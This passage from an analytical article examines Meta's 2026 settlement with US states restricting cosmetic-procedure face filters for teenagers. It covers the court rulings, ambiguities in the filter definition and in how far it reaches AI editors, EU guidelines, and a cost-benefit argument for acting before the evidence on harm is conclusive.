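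The states allege that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, received memos about these consultations in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg personally nixed ban on harmful plastic surgery filters, lawsuit claims*. They also allege that he cancelled a meeting on the subject in early April, then vetoed the ban and dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic".

One of the documents also told Meta's leaders that academics had shown that "Facebook and Instagram use is associated with body image issues and anxiety". That finding is only an association, and it concerns use of the platforms rather than filters. The experts had little better research to draw on. The Toronto selfie experiment, published in 2018, found retouching no worse than posting an untouched photo. Niu's filter experiment did not come out until 2021, and the slimming-filter experiment by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz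 until 2025. So the experts' near-unanimity in early 2020 probably reflected professional judgement more than experiments on filters. That judgement deserves some weight, particularly on eating disorders and body dysmorphic disorder, but it can't measure how large an effect is or how many users it reaches.

Meta replied in 2023 that filters exist on every major platform and smartphone camera, and that it already prohibits any that "directly promote" cosmetic surgery, a different skin colour or drastic weight loss. That rule covers a filter that draws a surgeon's marker lines on the skin, but it may not cover one that gives the user a smaller nose, even though the smaller nose could have a stronger effect on how the user sees their real one.

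### What the court did and didn't decide

The states sued in October 2023. A year later the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, narrowed the case because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for content their users post. Of the many product features the states had called unfair, she let them pursue only three kinds, including appearance-altering filters. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta’s bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230*, she wanted more information about filters made by third parties before deciding on the evidence about them.

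Meta then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing among other things that the states had too little evidence that the filters did harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in a few lines of its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found enough evidence for a trial on whether the design of Meta's platforms harms teenagers "by causing compulsive use".

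Compulsive use is a different harm from lower self-esteem. Someone could use Instagram compulsively without ever opening a filter, or feel worse about their face after using a filter once. The judge's examples here concerned Meta's tools for limiting screen time, and she didn't discuss any filter study. At this stage, a court must also read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion. The ruling therefore means that a jury could have heard the claim about filters, not that the judge believed it.

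Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026). The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, making the agreement enforceable by the court, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta continued to deny the allegations.

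The settlement also limits teenagers to two hours a day by default, blocks the apps overnight, hides the number of likes and costs Meta up to $17 billion over ten years. Giving up some filters was a small concession by comparison, so Meta could have agreed to it whether or not it thought the evidence was strong.

The states differ in how they describe that evidence. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the filters among "features known to be harmful". The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* refers to "potentially harmful beauty standards", which fits the research better. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more sceptical, saying that filters and like counts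 "ostensibly harm" some teenagers' sense of self-worth.

### The definition of a cosmetic procedure filter

EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta’s Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026) reports that the settlement defines a "Cosmetic Procedure Filter" as one that distorts, sculpts, redefines or idealises the user's face in a way that would otherwise take cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up. It exempts fantasy characters, animal effects, parody and extreme distortions, as well as skin smoothing and make-up effects that leave the structure of the face alone and don't meaningfully change skin tone. From 27 February 2027, in the states that signed, Meta must disable the covered filters for users whose stated or predicted age is 13 to 17.

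| Edit | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Smoother skin | No |
| An elf's pointed ears and chin | No, because it is a fantasy effect |
| Fuller lips and higher cheekbones | Yes, if the result would take surgery or extreme make-up |
| A slightly narrower face | Unclear |
| A narrower waist | No, because the definition is about the face |
| "Make my nose smaller", typed into an AI editor on Instagram | Unclear |
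| The same request in another company's app | No, because only Meta is bound |

It is unclear whether the agreement covers a slightly narrower face, because the threshold can be read in two ways. Narrowing the jaw changes the structure of the face, so the exemption for smoothing doesn't apply. But weight loss can also make a face narrower, and contouring make-up can make it look narrower. If the test is whether only surgery could produce the result, many slimming filters wouldn't be covered. If the test is whether the face looks surgically altered, even a small change to the jaw might be covered. The agreement gives no examples of such borderline edits.

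The rule's threshold also doesn't match the research. The rule would probably cover Niu's filter, which briefly raised women's appearance self-esteem. Skin smoothing stays legal, although of all edits it is the one that audits most clearly suggest AI editors make without being asked. If pictures are most harmful when users find them believable enough to compare themselves with, a threshold based on surgery would cover some of the less harmful edits and miss some of the worse ones. Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old activist quoted in NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026), says she can easily dismiss an obviously AI-generated picture but compares herself with people who are "just slightly edited". She was talking about other people's videos, though, not edits of her own face.

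Leaving out the body is a larger gap. The Chinese panel, the strongest long-term study, measured body satisfaction, and some of the young Australians who described dramatic edits had narrowed their waists. Florencia Solari, who designs AR effects, told NPR that fashion is already moving from the sculpted "Instagram face" towards extreme thinness. Meta's older ban on filters that directly promote extreme weight loss might cover some body-slimming effects, but probably not a filter that only slightly narrows the waist.

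The states were supposed to settle some of these doubts in a letter to Meta, due on 27 October 2026, with examples of filters that do and don't meet the definition. NPR reported two days before the deadline that the states were still working on it, and no version appears to have been published since. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what happens if the states disagree, for instance about whether lifting the eyebrows is acceptable.

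### Whether the rule reaches a written request

Descriptions of the agreement differ on whether it bans only augmented reality (AR) effects or also covers the edits that generative tools make. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the banned filters as AR effects, with lip fillers and jawline enhancements as examples. EconoTimes refers more broadly to edits. If only AR effects count, a teenager could still ask an AI tool on Instagram to redraw a still photo with a smaller nose. If the ban depends on the result, not the software, the tool should refuse, because a smaller nose would take surgery.

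The broader reading would be much harder to enforce. Meta can inspect a preset filter once and disable it for every teenager, but a generative editor has no list of effects to inspect. Meta would have to screen either the requests or the finished pictures. Screening requests would stop "make my nose smaller" but not changes the user didn't ask for, such as a narrower nose in a picture where they only requested a new background. Screening pictures would catch both, but the software would have to distinguish a reshaped nose from one that looks different because the model changed the lighting.

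Teenagers can also use filters in other apps. TikTok restricts beauty filters for under-18s, but Snapchat doesn't, and the settlement doesn't stop anyone from editing a selfie in another app and posting it on Instagram. Kelly Frasier, who co-wrote a study of social media and adolescents' body image, told NPR that filters will probably be obsolete within a few years and that lawmakers should regulate AI for minors more broadly.

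### European guidelines and AI companies' own rules

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online recommend that platforms switch off, by default for minors, filters that can be associated with negative effects on body image, self-esteem or mental health. Because an association is enough, the guidelines effectively rely only on premise 1, that people who alter their pictures more feel worse. The Commission avoids having to define surgery or extreme make-up, but each platform has to work out which filters the research links to these effects, and most surveys don't distinguish between individual filters.

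The weaker standard of evidence comes with a weaker remedy, since users can change a default and the guidelines aren't themselves binding, although the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. That duty applies to services that spread users' content to the public. An app that returns an edited photo only to the person who asked for it would probably fall outside the guidelines, even if it made the same change as a TikTok filter.

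Rules for generative editors therefore come mainly from the companies that make them. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that teenagers' linked accounts would get extra protection from content including "extreme beauty ideals". Parents could also switch off image generation, including photo editing. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and named body image and disordered eating among the subjects that need extra care.

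These rules are broader than the Meta settlement because they aren't limited to the face or to a type of software, but they are also vaguer. A teenager who asks to look extremely thin is clearly asking for an extreme ideal, but one who asks for a slightly smaller nose may not be. Switching off image generation avoids this ambiguity but also blocks harmless edits. Companies also have reasons to encourage edits to people's looks, as Google does when it suggests makeovers.

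### Acting before the evidence is in

The main argument for acting now is that waiting could also do harm. An experiment that exposed 14-year-olds to slimming filters for a year would be hard to justify, so proof of lasting harm in teenagers may never come. Clinicians describe patients with body dysmorphic disorder who build filters into their rituals. Lerner told NPR that experimenting with beauty filters had contributed to her eating disorder. She had also tried to fix her nose with AI, and said she was "still living with this nose that I see in the mirror". Her account closely matches what social self-comparison predicts, but one activist's experience isn't evidence of how common this is.

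A simple calculation shows when a ban makes sense without proof. Let p be the probability that a filter harms its users on balance, H the size of the harm if it does, and B the benefit if it doesn't. Allowing the filter is then worth:

(1 − p) × B − p × H

A ban does better when this is negative, which happens when:

p > B / (B + H)

If the possible harm is four times the possible benefit, a ban is justified once the probability of harm exceeds 20%. People who accept a ban on surgery-style filters for teenagers may do so because they think such filters have little to offer, even if they agree that the experiments are weak.

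The same reasoning counts against restricting a whole AI editor. An editor has many uses unrelated to beauty, and only about a sixth of the requests in the Australian study of personal photos concerned appearance. If an editor's benefit is ten times that of the filter and the possible harm is the same, the threshold rises from 20% to about 71%. A rule that refused only certain requests from teenagers would sacrifice much less, so it would need less evidence. (The ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them.)

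Opponents of acting early can also argue that the ban may not address the cause of the harm. If the harm comes from taking a selfie and posting it for others to judge, as the Toronto experiment suggests, teenagers will still be harmed without the filter, and some may feel worse about posting their unfiltered faces. The charge of paternalism also has some force, because some young people use filters for fun or to hide a birthmark, and a ban overrides their judgement about what makes them feel better. That objection is weaker for 13-year-olds than for adults, whom the settlement does not restrict. IAPP notes that a legislature would almost certainly never attempt such a prescriptive rule. Lawmakers would have had to defend it publicly, while a settlement needed only the parties' agreement and a judge's signature.

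Kopp (2026), of the Center for Digital Democracy, instead criticises the settlement for not changing Meta's advertising business, which rewards the company for holding young people's attention. This objection is stronger for features that prolong use than for filters, whose suspected harm doesn't depend on how long someone stays on the app.

Researchers could compare teenagers in the states that signed the settlement with teenagers in Florida, Texas and New Mexico, which didn't, before and after February 2027. But Meta has the same six months to introduce the time limits, the overnight block and the hidden like counts. If teenagers in the participating states then feel better about their looks, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement came from losing the filters. Meta could help separate the effects by disabling the filters a few months early in some of those states, chosen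 at random.
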